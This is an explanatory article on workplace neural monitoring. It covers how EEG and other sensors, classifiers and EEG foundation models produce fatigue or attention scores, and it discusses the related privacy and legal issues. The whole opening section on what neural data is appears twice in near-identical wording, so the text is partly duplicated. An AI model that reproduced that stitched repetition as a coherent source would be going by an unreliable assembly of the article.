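# Brain monitoring at work: neural data, AI and the law

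## What is neural data, and why would an employer collect it?

Brain monitoring at work uses wearable sensors to record activity in workers' nervous systems, and software to estimate from the recording how tired, attentive or stressed each person is. The sensors are built into caps, headbands, headphones and earbuds. Until recently they were used mostly in hospitals and research laboratories, but smaller, cheaper hardware and better pattern-finding software have made them practical for employers. Lawmakers have begun to respond. Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity in 2021, and Colorado extended its privacy act to neural data in 2024. In November 2025 the 194 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. Much of the dispute is about whether an employer can require an unwilling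 worker to wear a sensor.

Neurotechnology is any device that records or changes the activity of the nervous system, from a headband that records brain waves to an implant that stimulates the brain to relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Neural data is the information that comes from measuring the nervous system's activity, but publications and statutes differ on exactly what it includes. *Towards a Governance Framework for Brain Data* (Ienca, Fins and colleagues, 2021) limits its definition to quantitative data about the structure, activity and function of the human brain. *TechDispatch on Neurodata* (2024), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, covers the whole nervous system and includes conclusions that follow directly from the data, such as a person's emotions or preferences.

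### What the sensors measure

The brain and spinal cord make up the central nervous system. The peripheral nervous system is the network of nerves connecting them to the muscles, skin, heart and other organs. Bending a finger uses both. The brain's motor cortex sends electrical signals down the spinal cord, nerve cells there pass them on to the muscle, and the muscle fibres contract. Engineers can place a sensor at several points along that route, and its position largely determines what it can detect.

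Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp or in the ear. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of many nerve cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. EEG tracks changes to the millisecond, but the signal is faint and noisy after crossing the skull. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* (Hamann, van Klaren and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems with many wet electrodes still give the best signal but are bulky and slow to set up. Dry electrodes give a noisier recording but go on quickly, which makes them the realistic choice for someone starting a shift.

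Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light instead. A headband shines near-infrared light through the forehead and measures how much comes back. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs this light differently from blood that has given its oxygen up, and busy brain regions draw in more oxygenated blood, so the device can estimate which regions are working harder. This measure is indirect and slow. In *Mental workload assessment by monitoring brain, heart, and eye*, Mark, Curtin and colleagues (2024) took 500 EEG readings a second from each electrode but only two fNIRS readings a second. But fNIRS tolerates movement well. The *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* explains that, because hair can interfere with the light, fNIRS is most reliable over areas such as the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, which handles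 planning and other executive tasks.

Implanted electrodes record from inside the skull, so their signals are much cleaner. Researchers have used them to turn brain activity into language at speeds comparable with ordinary computer input. They require neurosurgery and are used for medical purposes, such as controlling a prosthetic limb or treating epilepsy, so an employer seems unlikely to demand one. But a paralysed employee might well use one at work, and the employer's computers would then receive signals from that person's brain.

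Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles, where the brain's signals for movement arrive. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes a wristband built at Meta, the owner of Facebook, that reads muscle signals through the skin. The researchers trained its software on recordings from between 162 and 6,627 people, depending on the task. New users could then "write" with an empty hand at a median of 20.9 words a minute, without individual calibration.

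Such a wristband is a borderline case of a device that collects neural data. Meta's *Human-Computer Input via a Wrist-Based sEMG Wearable* (2025) says that the device detects only muscle activation and cannot observe the brain or a user's "inner thoughts". Meta has a commercial interest in that answer, but the anatomy supports it, because a wrist sensor cannot detect a thought that never becomes a command to a muscle. Yet Kaifosh and Reardon themselves call the muscle signal a window into the central nervous system's commands. The signal can also reveal more than visible behaviour does. In preliminary research that Meta cites, people with spinal cord injuries and paralysed hands still produced enough electrical activity at the wrist for the software to identify the movement they intended.

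### Active and passive interfaces

A brain-computer interface (BCI) sends brain signals to a computer, which acts on them. An active BCI lets users do things deliberately through mental activity alone, such as move a cursor or pick letters on a screen. A passive BCI estimates the wearer's state without any deliberate action from them. *Analyzing Passive BCI Signals to Control Adaptive Automation Devices* describes an experiment in a real driving environment, where the driver also did a side task that imitated the car's warning and information systems. When the system detected high mental workload, it interrupted the side task without a command from the driver.

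Monitoring for fatigue or attention is passive in this sense. The wearer can reliably stop it only by taking the device off, whereas someone using an active BCI can stop communicating by no longer trying to.

### Recording, score and decision

Suppose a mining company gives EEG headbands to the drivers of its haul trucks. The recording is the stream of voltages from the electrodes. An eight-hour shift would yield about 460 million numbers with 32 electrodes and the sampling rate Mark and colleagues used in the laboratory. A simpler headband would yield fewer, but still far more than anyone could read. The score is what software computes from that stream, such as a fatigue level of 4 out of 5. The decision is what a manager does about the score, such as radioing the driver to take a break or opening a disciplinary file.

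Artificial intelligence turns the recording into a score. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) compares raw signals to ink on paper because they have no meaning until an algorithm finds patterns that correspond to a mental state. Without such a model, the mining company could not learn anything about its drivers' mental states from the voltages it records.

People often treat these stages as one, but each can go wrong separately. If an electrode slips, the recording is bad. A model trained on other people's brain data may produce a wrong score from a good recording. And a manager can punish a driver because of a correct fatigue score when the manager's own roster caused the fatigue.

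The stages also leave different records. In the EDPS's general scheme, the system stores the raw data, often on remote servers, and also stores the results to keep a history. If a company keeps the voltages, it can run a new model on them next year to look for something that nobody mentioned to the driver, but it can learn little more if it keeps only the 4. Some writers therefore want separate terms. *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* reserves "neural data" for information about the brain's structure and function, and uses "mental data" once someone interprets that information to infer what is going on in a person's mind.

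### Heart rate, eyes and faces

An employer can form a view of a worker's mental state without a brain sensor. The intervals between heartbeats vary less when a person is working hard mentally, and skin conducts electricity better when the sweat glands are active. *Fuzzy-Based Sensor Fusion for Cognitive Load Assessment in Inclusive Manufacturing Strategies* treats both measures as established ways to track mental effort. Eye trackers detect fatigue from blinks, pupil size and gaze movement. Software can also infer emotion from video of a face, though the EDPS considers AI emotion recognition scientifically unproven.

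UNESCO places eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance outside neural data, in a second category that can still support inferences about mental states. The anatomical line is less clear than the two categories suggest, because nerves also regulate the heart and sweat glands. The categories differ in how directly the measurements reflect mental activity. A racing heart may reflect a hard problem, a flight of stairs or too much coffee. EEG and fNIRS measure the brain itself, so their signals have fewer possible bodily explanations, although they can also be ambiguous.

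Some experimental evidence suggests that the brain sensors add information. Mark and colleagues fitted 23 volunteers with six kinds of sensor at once, two each for the brain, heart and eyes, and tested them on easy and hard versions of six mental tasks over four weekly sessions. All the sensor types were somewhat sensitive to workload, but the brain measures in particular showed differences between the easy and hard versions and between kinds of task. The volunteers had a mean age of 23 and sat at a desk, so the result is weak evidence about warehouse work.

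Ienca and colleagues give three further reasons for treating brain data as distinctive. It is the most direct measurable correlate of mental states. People mostly cannot control it consciously, so they cannot choose what to withhold. And a stored recording may reveal more as science and software improve. The researchers acknowledge that current devices cannot decode thoughts fully or in detail. I would add that the second and third reasons apply to other data too. Few people can control the size of their pupils, and a stored video also becomes more revealing as software improves.

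## What is neural data, and why would an employer collect it?

Brain monitoring at work uses sensors to record activity in workers' nervous systems, and software to estimate from the recordings how tired, attentive or stressed each person is. The sensors are built into caps, headbands, headphones and earbuds. Until recently they were used mostly in hospitals and research laboratories, but smaller, cheaper hardware and better pattern-finding software have made them practical for employers. Lawmakers have begun to respond. Chile wrote protection for brain activity into its constitution in 2021, and Colorado extended its privacy act to neural data in 2024 (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024, *Beyond neural data*). In November 2025 the 194 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. Much of the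 dispute is over whether an employer can require a worker to wear a sensor when the worker would rather not.

Neurotechnology is any device that records or changes the activity of the nervous system, such as a headband that records brain waves or an implant that stimulates the brain to relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Neural data is the information that comes from measuring nervous system activity, but definitions vary. *Towards a Governance Framework for Brain Data* (Ienca, Fins and colleagues, 2021) includes only quantitative data about the structure, activity and function of the human brain. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, uses a broader definition. Its *TechDispatch on Neurodata* (2024) covers the whole nervous system and includes conclusions that follow directly from the data, such as a person's emotional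 cues or preferences. Legal definitions also vary by jurisdiction.

### What the sensors measure

The brain and the spinal cord make up the central nervous system. The peripheral nervous system is the network of nerves connecting them to the muscles, skin, heart and other organs. Bending a finger involves both. The brain's motor cortex sends electrical signals down the spinal cord, nerve cells there pass them on to the muscle, and the muscle fibres contract. Engineers can place a sensor at several points along that route, and its position largely determines what it can detect.

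Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp or in the ear. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of many nerve cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. EEG tracks changes to the millisecond, but the signal is faint and noisy after crossing the skull. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* (Hamann, van Klaren and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems with many wet electrodes still give the best signal but are bulky and slow to set up. Dry electrodes tend to give a noisier recording, but they go on quickly, so they are the realistic choice for someone starting a shift.

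Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses a headband that shines near-infrared light through the forehead and measures how much comes back. Blood carrying oxygen absorbs this light differently from blood that has given it up, and busy brain regions draw in more oxygenated blood, so the device can estimate which regions are working harder. This measure is indirect and slow. *Mental workload assessment by monitoring brain, heart, and eye* (Mark, Curtin and colleagues, 2024) recorded 500 EEG readings a second from each electrode but only two fNIRS readings a second. But fNIRS tolerates movement well. The *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* explains that fNIRS is most reliable over areas such as the prefrontal cortex, which sits behind the forehead and handles planning and other executive tasks, because hair can interfere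 with the light elsewhere.

Electrodes implanted inside the skull give much cleaner signals. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) notes that implants have turned brain activity into language at speeds comparable with ordinary computer input. Implants require neurosurgery, however, and are used for medical purposes such as controlling a prosthetic limb or treating epilepsy. An employer is unlikely to demand one, but a paralysed employee might come to work with one, and the employer's computers could then receive signals from that person's brain.

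Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles, which receive signals from the brain through the nerves. Kaifosh and Reardon, who work at Facebook's owner, Meta, describe a wristband that reads muscle signals through the skin. They trained its software on recordings from between 162 and 6,627 people, depending on the task. New users could then "write" with an empty hand at a median of 20.9 words a minute, without individual calibration.

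Such a wristband is a borderline case of a device that collects neural data. Meta's *Human-Computer Input via a Wrist-Based sEMG Wearable* (2025) says that the device detects only muscle activation and cannot observe the brain or a user's "inner thoughts". Meta has an obvious commercial interest in that answer, but the anatomy supports it, because a wrist sensor cannot detect a thought that never becomes a command to a muscle. Yet Kaifosh and Reardon themselves call the muscle signal a window into the central nervous system's commands. The signal can also reveal more than visible behaviour. In preliminary research that Meta cites, people with spinal cord injuries and paralysed hands still produced enough electrical activity at the wrist for the software to identify the movement they intended.

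### Active and passive interfaces

A brain-computer interface (BCI) passes signals from the brain to a computer, which acts on them. With an active BCI, the user controls something on purpose, for example by moving a cursor through mental activity alone. A passive BCI estimates the wearer's state without any deliberate act by the wearer. *Analyzing Passive BCI Signals to Control Adaptive Automation Devices* describes an experiment in a real driving environment, in which the driver also did a side task that imitated the car's warning and information systems. When the system detected high mental workload, it interrupted the side task without any command from the driver.

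Monitoring for fatigue or attention is passive in this sense, so the only dependable way for the wearer to stop it is to take the device off. Someone using an active BCI can also stop communicating by no longer trying to.

### Recording, score and decision

Suppose a mining company gives EEG headbands to the drivers of its haul trucks. The recording is the stream of voltages from the electrodes. With 32 electrodes and the sampling rate Mark and colleagues used in the laboratory, an eight-hour shift would yield about 460 million numbers. A simpler headband would yield fewer, but still far more than anyone could read. The score is what software computes from that stream, such as a fatigue level of 4 out of 5. The decision is what a manager does in response, such as radioing the driver to take a break or opening a disciplinary file.

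Artificial intelligence turns the recording into a score. Magee and colleagues compare raw signals to ink on paper, which conveys something only once a reader finds the pattern in it. Without a model, the mining company would have a large file of voltages but could learn nothing from it about its drivers.

People often treat these stages as one, but each can go wrong separately. If an electrode slips, the recording is bad. A model trained on other people's brain recordings may misread a good one. The score may also measure something nobody has clearly defined. Schneegass, Dritsa and colleagues (2026) point out in *The CHI26 Workshop on the Future of Cognitive Personal Informatics* that, unlike steps, which can be counted, attention is intangible and depends on the person and the task. Even when the score is correct, a manager can punish a driver for fatigue caused by a roster the manager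 drew up.

In the general scheme that the EDPS sets out, the system stores the raw data, often on remote servers, and keeps a history of the results. A company that keeps the voltages can run a new model on them next year to infer something that nobody mentioned to the driver, whereas it could learn little more from the 4 alone. Some writers therefore want separate terms. *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* uses "neural data" for information that mainly reflects the brain's structure and function, and "mental data" once someone interprets it to infer what is going on in a person's mind.

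### Heart rate, eyes and faces

An employer can form a view of a worker's mental state without a brain sensor. The intervals between heartbeats vary less during mental effort, and the skin's electrical conductance changes with sweat gland activity. *Fuzzy-Based Sensor Fusion for Cognitive Load Assessment in Inclusive Manufacturing Strategies* lists both measures among the most widely studied ways to track mental workload. Eye trackers can pick up signs of fatigue in blinks, pupil size and gaze movement. Software can also draw conclusions about emotion from video of a face, though the EDPS considers the scientific validity of AI emotion recognition unproven.

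UNESCO's Recommendation covers both neural data, such as EEG, and a separate category that includes eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance. The anatomical distinction is less clear than these categories suggest, because nerves also regulate the heart and sweat glands. The measurements differ in how directly they reflect mental activity. A racing heart may result from working on a hard problem or from climbing stairs. EEG and fNIRS take their measurements from the brain, so there are fewer other bodily explanations for what they detect, although brain signals can be ambiguous too.

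Some experimental evidence suggests that brain sensors add information. Mark and colleagues fitted 23 volunteers with six kinds of sensor at once, two each for the brain, heart and eyes, and set them six mental tasks in easier and harder versions over four weekly sessions. Sensitivity to workload varied within every type of sensor, and the brain measures in particular showed differences between conditions and between kinds of task. The volunteers had a mean age of 23 and sat at a desk, so the result may not apply to warehouse work.

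Ienca and colleagues give further reasons for treating brain data as distinctive. They call it the most direct correlate of mental states, and say people mostly cannot consciously control it, and so cannot choose what to hold back. A stored recording may also reveal more as science and software improve, though they say current devices cannot decode thoughts in any full or detailed way. The points about control and stored recordings apply to other data too, since few people can control their pupils and old video also becomes more revealing with better software. Magee and colleagues conclude that protecting neural data alone is too narrow, and would group it with heart, eye and similar data as "cognitive biometrics". Neural data is harder to collect secretly, however, because a worker knows about a headband, while a camera across the room can collect data from someone who has no idea it is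 there.

### Why employers want it

Accident prevention is the easiest motive to defend, and aviation illustrates the reasoning. The industry is considering flights with a single pilot at the controls for part or all of the journey. Hamann and colleagues describe mental fatigue as a state between alertness and sleepiness that a break can reverse, so detecting it early is useful. But it is hard to detect. A lone pilot may not notice the decline and has no colleague to point it out. Automation leaves few control movements to check for errors. Questionnaires interrupt the work and depend on the pilot answering truthfully. A sensor on the head could measure fatigue continuously without relying on the pilot's word, though Hamann and colleagues warn that most of the evidence comes from simple laboratory tasks. UNESCO sees similar potential for truck drivers and machine operators.

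Employers may also want more output. *The ethical, legal and social issues of neuroergonomics in the workplace* (Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf, 2026) explains a measure called neural efficiency, which is task performance minus the mental effort that brain activity indicates. Two clerks who process the same number of claims would look identical in an ordinary productivity report, but neural efficiency could show that one is straining while the other has capacity to spare. An employer could use that to share out the work more fairly or simply to give the second clerk more of it. The paper raises the possibility of contracts that set working hours by measured mental workload.

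Other uses concern the workplace more than the individual. Researchers have used fNIRS to compare ergonomic workstations with poorly designed ones, and have found that pedalling at an "active" desk competes with the task for mental resources. A study of coal miners found significant differences in cognitive ability before and after a shift, which could help a company plan its rosters. The EDPS also lists recruitment and promotion among the workplace uses of neural data.

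These motives call for different data. A study of desks can use volunteers and discard their names. A fatigue alarm must identify the wearer, but perhaps only for as long as it takes to arrange a break. Selecting staff requires a score linked to a name, and someone's job depends on that score. An employer that can justify the alarm on safety grounds still needs a separate justification for putting neural data in personnel files.

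### What workers stand to gain and lose

Drivers have a strong interest in not falling asleep at the wheel. Workers may also gain from better rosters and equipment, and Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf see the technology as a way to find better accommodations for neurodivergent staff. BCIs could let people with motor or speech impairments return to work. Paul Brandt-Rauf, a biomedical engineer and occupational physician, argues in Live Science's *'Neuroergonomics' aims to monitor workers' brains to boost productivity. Is that... okay?* that the technology could help employers adapt tasks to people rather than people to tasks.

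The sensors are useful for safety work because their readings do not depend on the worker's word, but this also creates some of the risks, since workers lose the choice of what to disclose. A headband may reveal a bad night's sleep or a wandering mind that an employee would never mention to a supervisor. UNESCO also warns of implicit pressure to comply and of discrimination against those who decline. Farahany, a legal scholar at Duke University who has written on neurotechnology at work, adds the loss of trust between staff and employer as another risk.

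The employer may not be the only party holding the data. Magee and colleagues cite a review by the Neurorights Foundation, a campaign group, which found that all thirty neurotechnology companies it examined kept broad rights over the neural data they collected. Brandt-Rauf notes that employers may also become able to detect brain disease through monitoring, which could lead to an employee getting treatment or losing their job.

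## How does software turn brain signals into a fatigue or attention score?

To turn a truck driver's brain waves into a fatigue level of 4, software has to clean the recording, measure its slow and fast rhythms, and compare them with recordings from people whose tiredness has already been assessed. SmartCap Technologies, an Australian company, makes fatigue-monitoring headwear for equipment operators. Its undated document *Fatigue Levels* describes a complete commercial system that works this way.

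### From the electrode to the alert

*A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (Shukla, Torres and colleagues, 2025) gives the voltages at the scalp as 2 to 500 millionths of a volt, so noise from a poor contact can easily obscure them. Laboratory researchers check the electrical resistance at each electrode before they start. SmartCap's band has dry electrodes made of conductive thread, which rest against the forehead. *SmartCap Validation* (Bongers, 2015) describes a University of Chile assessment in which 15 volunteers wore the band alongside a medical EEG recorder for 20 minutes. The researchers found similar overall frequency patterns in the two recordings and rarely had to stop to adjust the band. However, Bongers was an executive of the firm that supplied the device, and a headband shifts less on a volunteer at a screen than on a driver on a rough haul road.

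The electronics then sample the voltage many times a second. Sampling too slowly creates false signals, a problem called aliasing. At 256 readings a second, electrical noise at 250 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) shows up as a 6 Hz wave, which looks like a slow brain rhythm. To limit this, SmartCap's hardware weakens all frequencies above 40 Hz and takes 1,280 readings a second before reducing them to 256.

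The software then removes signals from outside the brain. A blink, for example, produces a large, slow wave at the forehead. SmartCap's filter weakens frequencies below about 2 Hz, which made the blink signals very small in the Chilean recordings. It also weakens any brain waves in that range.

Muscle noise is harder to remove because it overlaps with the fast rhythms the software needs. In *Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings*, Pope, Lewis and colleagues (2022) recorded EEG from six healthy volunteers before and after a drug completely paralysed their muscles. Before paralysis, power in the beta band (13 to 30 Hz) was around twice its level under paralysis, and the excess was larger away from the top of the head. The volunteers were resting with their heads supported, so a driver who is chewing, talking or bracing against a bump would probably produce more muscle noise.

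Researchers can remove much of the muscle noise in the beta band with independent component analysis. This method splits a recording into separate sources, and researchers discard the ones that look like muscle. But it needs many electrodes, and Pope, Lewis and colleagues recommend starting with at least 64. The SmartCap in the Chilean tests supplied two channels, both from the forehead, where muscle noise is strong.

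The software then cuts the signal into short windows and analyses each one. SmartCap's windows last five seconds, and a new one starts every second. *LBSNet* (2026), which describes a model for detecting driver fatigue, uses eight-second windows for one set of recordings and three-second windows for another. Longer windows react more slowly and can average away a microsleep, a lapse into sleep that may last only a few seconds. But they give a steadier measurement because they contain more cycles of each brain wave; three seconds contain only twelve cycles of a 4 Hz wave.

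For each window, the software uses a Fourier transform to calculate how strong the signal is at each frequency. It squares that strength to get the power, then adds up the power across a range of frequencies to get the band power. The theta band usually covers 4 to 8 Hz, alpha 8 to 13 Hz and beta 13 to 30 Hz. Theta and alpha power often increase as people become drowsy, and beta power often accompanies active attention, though there are many exceptions.

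The boundaries of the frequency bands also vary. *AttentivU*, which describes a device that gives learners feedback on their engagement, sets alpha at 7 to 11 Hz and beta at 11 to 20 Hz. Activity at 12 Hz would therefore raise the engagement score on that device but lower it on most others. Some programs also add up the power in a band while others average it, so two products can give different numbers for the same recording.

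A classifier converts the band powers into a category such as "alert" or "fatigued". SmartCap Technologies uses a series of artificial neural networks, which are equations that a computer adjusts until their output matches a set of labelled examples. Their input is the power at each step from 1 to 13 Hz, divided by the total power from 13 to 30 Hz. The company arrived at this formula after testing hundreds of combinations. It says it also runs tests on recordings left out of the training, which are essential because that much trial and error could produce a formula that fits the people in the sample only by chance.

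Results from single windows fluctuate, so the software smooths them. SmartCap reports a level only when seven consecutive calculations agree, which takes at least 17 seconds of EEG from the start of recording. If seven in a row do not agree within 60 seconds, the display reads "fatigue unknown". Seven matching results are weaker evidence than seven independent ones would be, because each five-second window shares four seconds with the one before. Smoothing also delays the warning, and a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 190 metres in 17 seconds.

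Finally, someone must choose the threshold for an alert. A low threshold catches more tired drivers but also flags more who aren't tired. The Chilean report gives an example of a system that detects every dangerous episode but wrongly flags 10% of other readings. If 5% of readings come from dangerous episodes, about two alarms in three are false. If only 1% do, fewer than one alarm in ten is genuine, even though the system is just as accurate. Even a correct alert can be misread. SmartCap Technologies stresses that its highest level, 4, indicates a raised risk of a microsleep and does not mean that one occurred.

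The company says the headwear discards the EEG once it has finished the calculations. If so, an employer could not reanalyze the EEG later, but a driver who disputed a level 4 score would also have no recording to check it against.

### Two classic formulas

Many attention scores descend from a NASA experiment on cockpit automation. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, compared several ways of measuring how involved a person was in a task. The one that worked best was

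engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

To choose the index, the researchers had a computer switch the task between manual and automatic control according to the person's EEG. In one condition, rising engagement switched the task to automatic, which should lower engagement again, so a good index should produce frequent switching. In the other condition, rising engagement kept the task manual, so a good index should produce long stretches in one mode. The beta / (alpha + theta) formula showed this contrast most clearly.

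*Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance* (Freeman, 1995) reports that the original experiment had only six participants, and that repeating it with 36 students produced the same pattern. Freeman's system also used whether the index was rising or falling, not its absolute level. So the original evidence supports using the formula to detect whether one person's engagement is rising or falling during a task, but gives an employer little support for ranking two clerks by their scores.

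For fatigue, researchers often turn the fraction upside down:

fatigue = (theta + alpha) / beta

*Using EEG spectral components to assess algorithms for detecting fatigue* (2009) compared this ratio with three others in 52 people during a monotonous driving session. All four ratios rose over time, and this one rose the most.

The table applies both formulas to one wearer in three states. All the band powers are invented.

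| State (invented numbers) | Theta | Alpha | Beta | Engagement | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 / 12 = 0.50 | 12 / 6 = 2.0 |
| Tired | 7 | 9 | 4 | 4 / 16 = 0.25 | 16 / 4 = 4.0 |
| Tired, with a clenched jaw | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 / 16 = 0.50 | 16 / 8 = 2.0 |

The engagement and fatigue formulas are reciprocals of each other, so if engagement halves when the wearer gets tired, fatigue doubles. A dashboard that shows both of these scores gives no more information than one that shows either alone.

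In the last row, muscle noise has doubled the beta power, so the tired wearer gets the same scores as the alert one. The driving study raises a similar problem. Its ratio rose mainly because beta fell, while theta stayed stable and alpha dropped slightly. Beta may have fallen because the drivers' brain activity was slowing, because their face and neck muscles were relaxing, or both.

*EEG and Eye Tracking Demonstrate Vigilance Enhancement with Challenge Integration* cites studies in which theta at the front of the head increased during demanding tasks that required more attention. A worker concentrating on a difficult problem could therefore get a higher fatigue ratio without being tired.

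Donoghue, Dominguez and Voytek (2020), in *Electrophysiological Frequency Band Ratio Measures Conflate Periodic and Aperiodic Neural Activity*, make the more basic objection that a band ratio mixes two parts of the EEG signal. One part is rhythms, which appear as peaks at particular frequencies. The other is a background that has some power at every frequency and declines as frequency rises. In simulations, the researchers produced the same change in the ratio of theta to beta by altering a rhythm's strength, frequency or width, or just the slope of the background. In EEG from 111 children and adults, that ratio mostly reflected the background. The researchers recommend measuring the peaks and the background separately.

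They also point out that people's rhythms peak at different frequencies, so fixed bands suit some people better than others. The two formulas above partly avoid this problem because they add theta and alpha together, so a peak on the boundary between those two bands counts the same whichever band it falls in, but the boundary between alpha and beta still matters.

The name of an index also doesn't reliably identify its formula. *Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks* notes that some studies use "engagement index" for beta divided by alpha alone, so a buyer needs to see the formula as well as the dashboard label.

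### What the training labels measure

Developers train a classifier on examples labeled with the right answer. Nobody can observe fatigue directly, so developers use something they can record as the label instead, and the classifier learns to predict that substitute.

SmartCap Technologies used two tests. In the Oxford Sleep Resistance test, or OSLER, a person in a quiet, dim room responds to a faint light every few seconds, and missed responses indicate sleep. In the Psychomotor Vigilance Test, a signal appears at unpredictable moments, and the person presses a button as soon as it does. The company therefore says its product measures "an individual's ability to resist sleep". This is narrower than claiming to measure fatigue, and much narrower than claiming to measure attention or effort.

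Public research datasets use other substitutes. *LBSNet* describes two common datasets. The first, SEED-VIG, contains recordings from 23 people in a driving simulator, with labels from an eye tracker that measured the share of time their eyes were closed. A value of 0.35 separates "alert" from "fatigued", so a driver at 0.34 and another at 0.36 get opposite labels. The second, SADT, has 11 people and takes its labels from their reaction times at that moment and over the recent past.

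A model trained on SEED-VIG learns to estimate eyelid closure from brain waves. SmartCap Technologies argues that eyelid closure is a poor guide to alertness in practice, because glare, dust and dry air also make people close their eyes. A model could match the eyelid-closure labels perfectly and still reproduce those errors. An employer might also reasonably ask why it needs EEG to estimate something a camera can record.

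Reaction times have a different weakness, in that a dangerously tired person may still respond quickly. The Chilean researchers describe a tired person's lapses as unpredictable from one moment to the next, since the person can stay alert through effort and then suddenly fail. Schneegass and colleagues add that two people can react equally fast with very different levels of mental effort.

Developers can also ask people how sleepy they feel, which captures the experience itself but, as with pilots, relies on self-awareness and honesty. Sleep researchers usually use expert scoring, in which trained staff assign a sleep stage to each stretch of EEG. This works better for identifying the transition into sleep than for judging whether a clerk is concentrating, because experts have no agreed EEG pattern for concentration. Driving errors, such as drifting out of lane, are the closest to what a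 safety manager cares about, but they are rare outside a simulator, and a skilled driver may make few of them even when tired.

The labels used to train the model should limit how an employer uses the score. If they came from a sleep resistance test, a high score is a reason to offer the driver a break, but it is weak evidence of whether the driver was working hard. A company that used the score in a performance review would be judging drivers on something the model wasn't trained to measure.

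### One wearer or everyone

People's brain waves differ even when they are equally alert. The Chilean report calls these differences the major source of confusion for any EEG fatigue algorithm. Developers can calibrate the system to each wearer or build a model meant to fit everyone.

Calibration starts with a baseline recording of the wearer in a known state. The software then expresses later readings relative to it, often as a z-score:

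z = (current value − baseline average) / baseline standard deviation

Suppose two drivers both have a fatigue ratio of 4.0 today (these numbers are also invented), so a fixed threshold would treat them the same. The first driver averages 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so z is 3, far above that driver's usual level. The second averages 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so z is 0.5, which is within that driver's usual range.

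BIOPAC, a supplier of physiological recording equipment, recommends using z-scores to compare people on its B-Alert system and says the system's general workload measure should be interpreted only in relative terms. It also tells people to avoid caffeine and nicotine immediately before the baseline recording. That could be hard to arrange for night-shift workers, and a baseline taken after a bad night would make tiredness look normal. Calibration can also set thresholds. *Toward a Hybrid Passive BCI for the Modulation of Sustained Attention* reports that the engagement index had proved unstable in adaptive games, so its researchers used several thresholds derived from each person's calibration session.

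SmartCap Technologies' "Universal Fatigue Algorithm", by contrast, needs no calibration, so a driver can put on a cap and start work. The company argues that rules written by experts fit most people but not all, and that a network trained on enough different people can cover the variation. The company also divides slow-wave power by fast-wave power to reduce the effect of differences in signal strength. Whether this works for a particular driver depends on whether the training data included people with similar brain activity. The document does not state how many people the company recorded or who they were.

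A compromise is to start with a general model and let it adjust to a new driver during use. *Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection with Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) takes this approach. This avoids a calibration session, but the model keeps changing, so the same brain activity could produce different scores on Monday and Friday. That would make it harder to audit a score after an accident.

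These options also affect how much data an employer needs. A personal baseline is a stored profile of one worker's brain activity, linked to a name, whereas a universal model can in principle score an anonymous wearer.

### Deep networks and foundation models

In the classic approach, people choose the features, such as theta or beta power. A deep network can instead learn features directly from the voltages. EEGNet, a small and widely used example, learns filters that pick out patterns over time and across electrodes. But it needs labelled examples, and the fatigue datasets above have only 23 and 11 people.

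Developers use EEG foundation models to try to get around this shortage. They first train a large network on many people's unlabelled recordings, a stage called pretraining, and then adapt it to a specific task with a much smaller labelled set. *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026) surveys 55 of these models. In the most common pretraining method, part of a recording is hidden and the network learns to fill it in. This requires no labels because the network's output can be checked against the original recording.

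A leading example is REVE, which El Ouahidi, Lys and colleagues (2025) presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes it as the largest EEG pretraining effort to date. Its training data comprise 61,415 hours of recordings from 24,274 people in 92 datasets. About 82% of those hours come from clinical recordings, and most public EEG data come from North America and Europe, so the training data don't represent a cross-section of workers.

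REVE divides the signal from each electrode into one-second patches that overlap slightly. A ten-second recording from 19 electrodes yields about 200 patches. The model converts each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for the electrode's position on the head, in three dimensions, and the patch's position in time. Earlier models often required a fixed arrangement of electrodes. Because REVE uses coordinates, it can accept recordings from headsets with different electrode layouts, which would be useful to a company that wanted to use it with a headband.

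The patches then go through a transformer, the type of network used in large language models. Each layer updates the representation of every patch using information from the other patches. The standard version has 22 layers and 69 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A small version has 12 million parameters and a large one has 408 million.

During pretraining, the researchers hide 55% of the patches. They hide whole blocks, covering neighbouring electrodes and neighbouring moments, because the model could otherwise guess a missing patch simply by copying the one next to it. The transformer processes the visible patches, and a smaller network, the decoder, reconstructs the hidden ones. The training objective is to minimise the average absolute error:

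L = (1 / |M|) × Σ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖₁, summed over the hidden patches i in M

Here M is the set of hidden patches, xᵢ is the real signal in patch i, and x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction. The researchers chose absolute error over squared error because squaring would give too much weight to the large spikes common in EEG. A second objective, with one-tenth of the weight, trains the model to reconstruct the hidden patches from a single summary of the whole recording.

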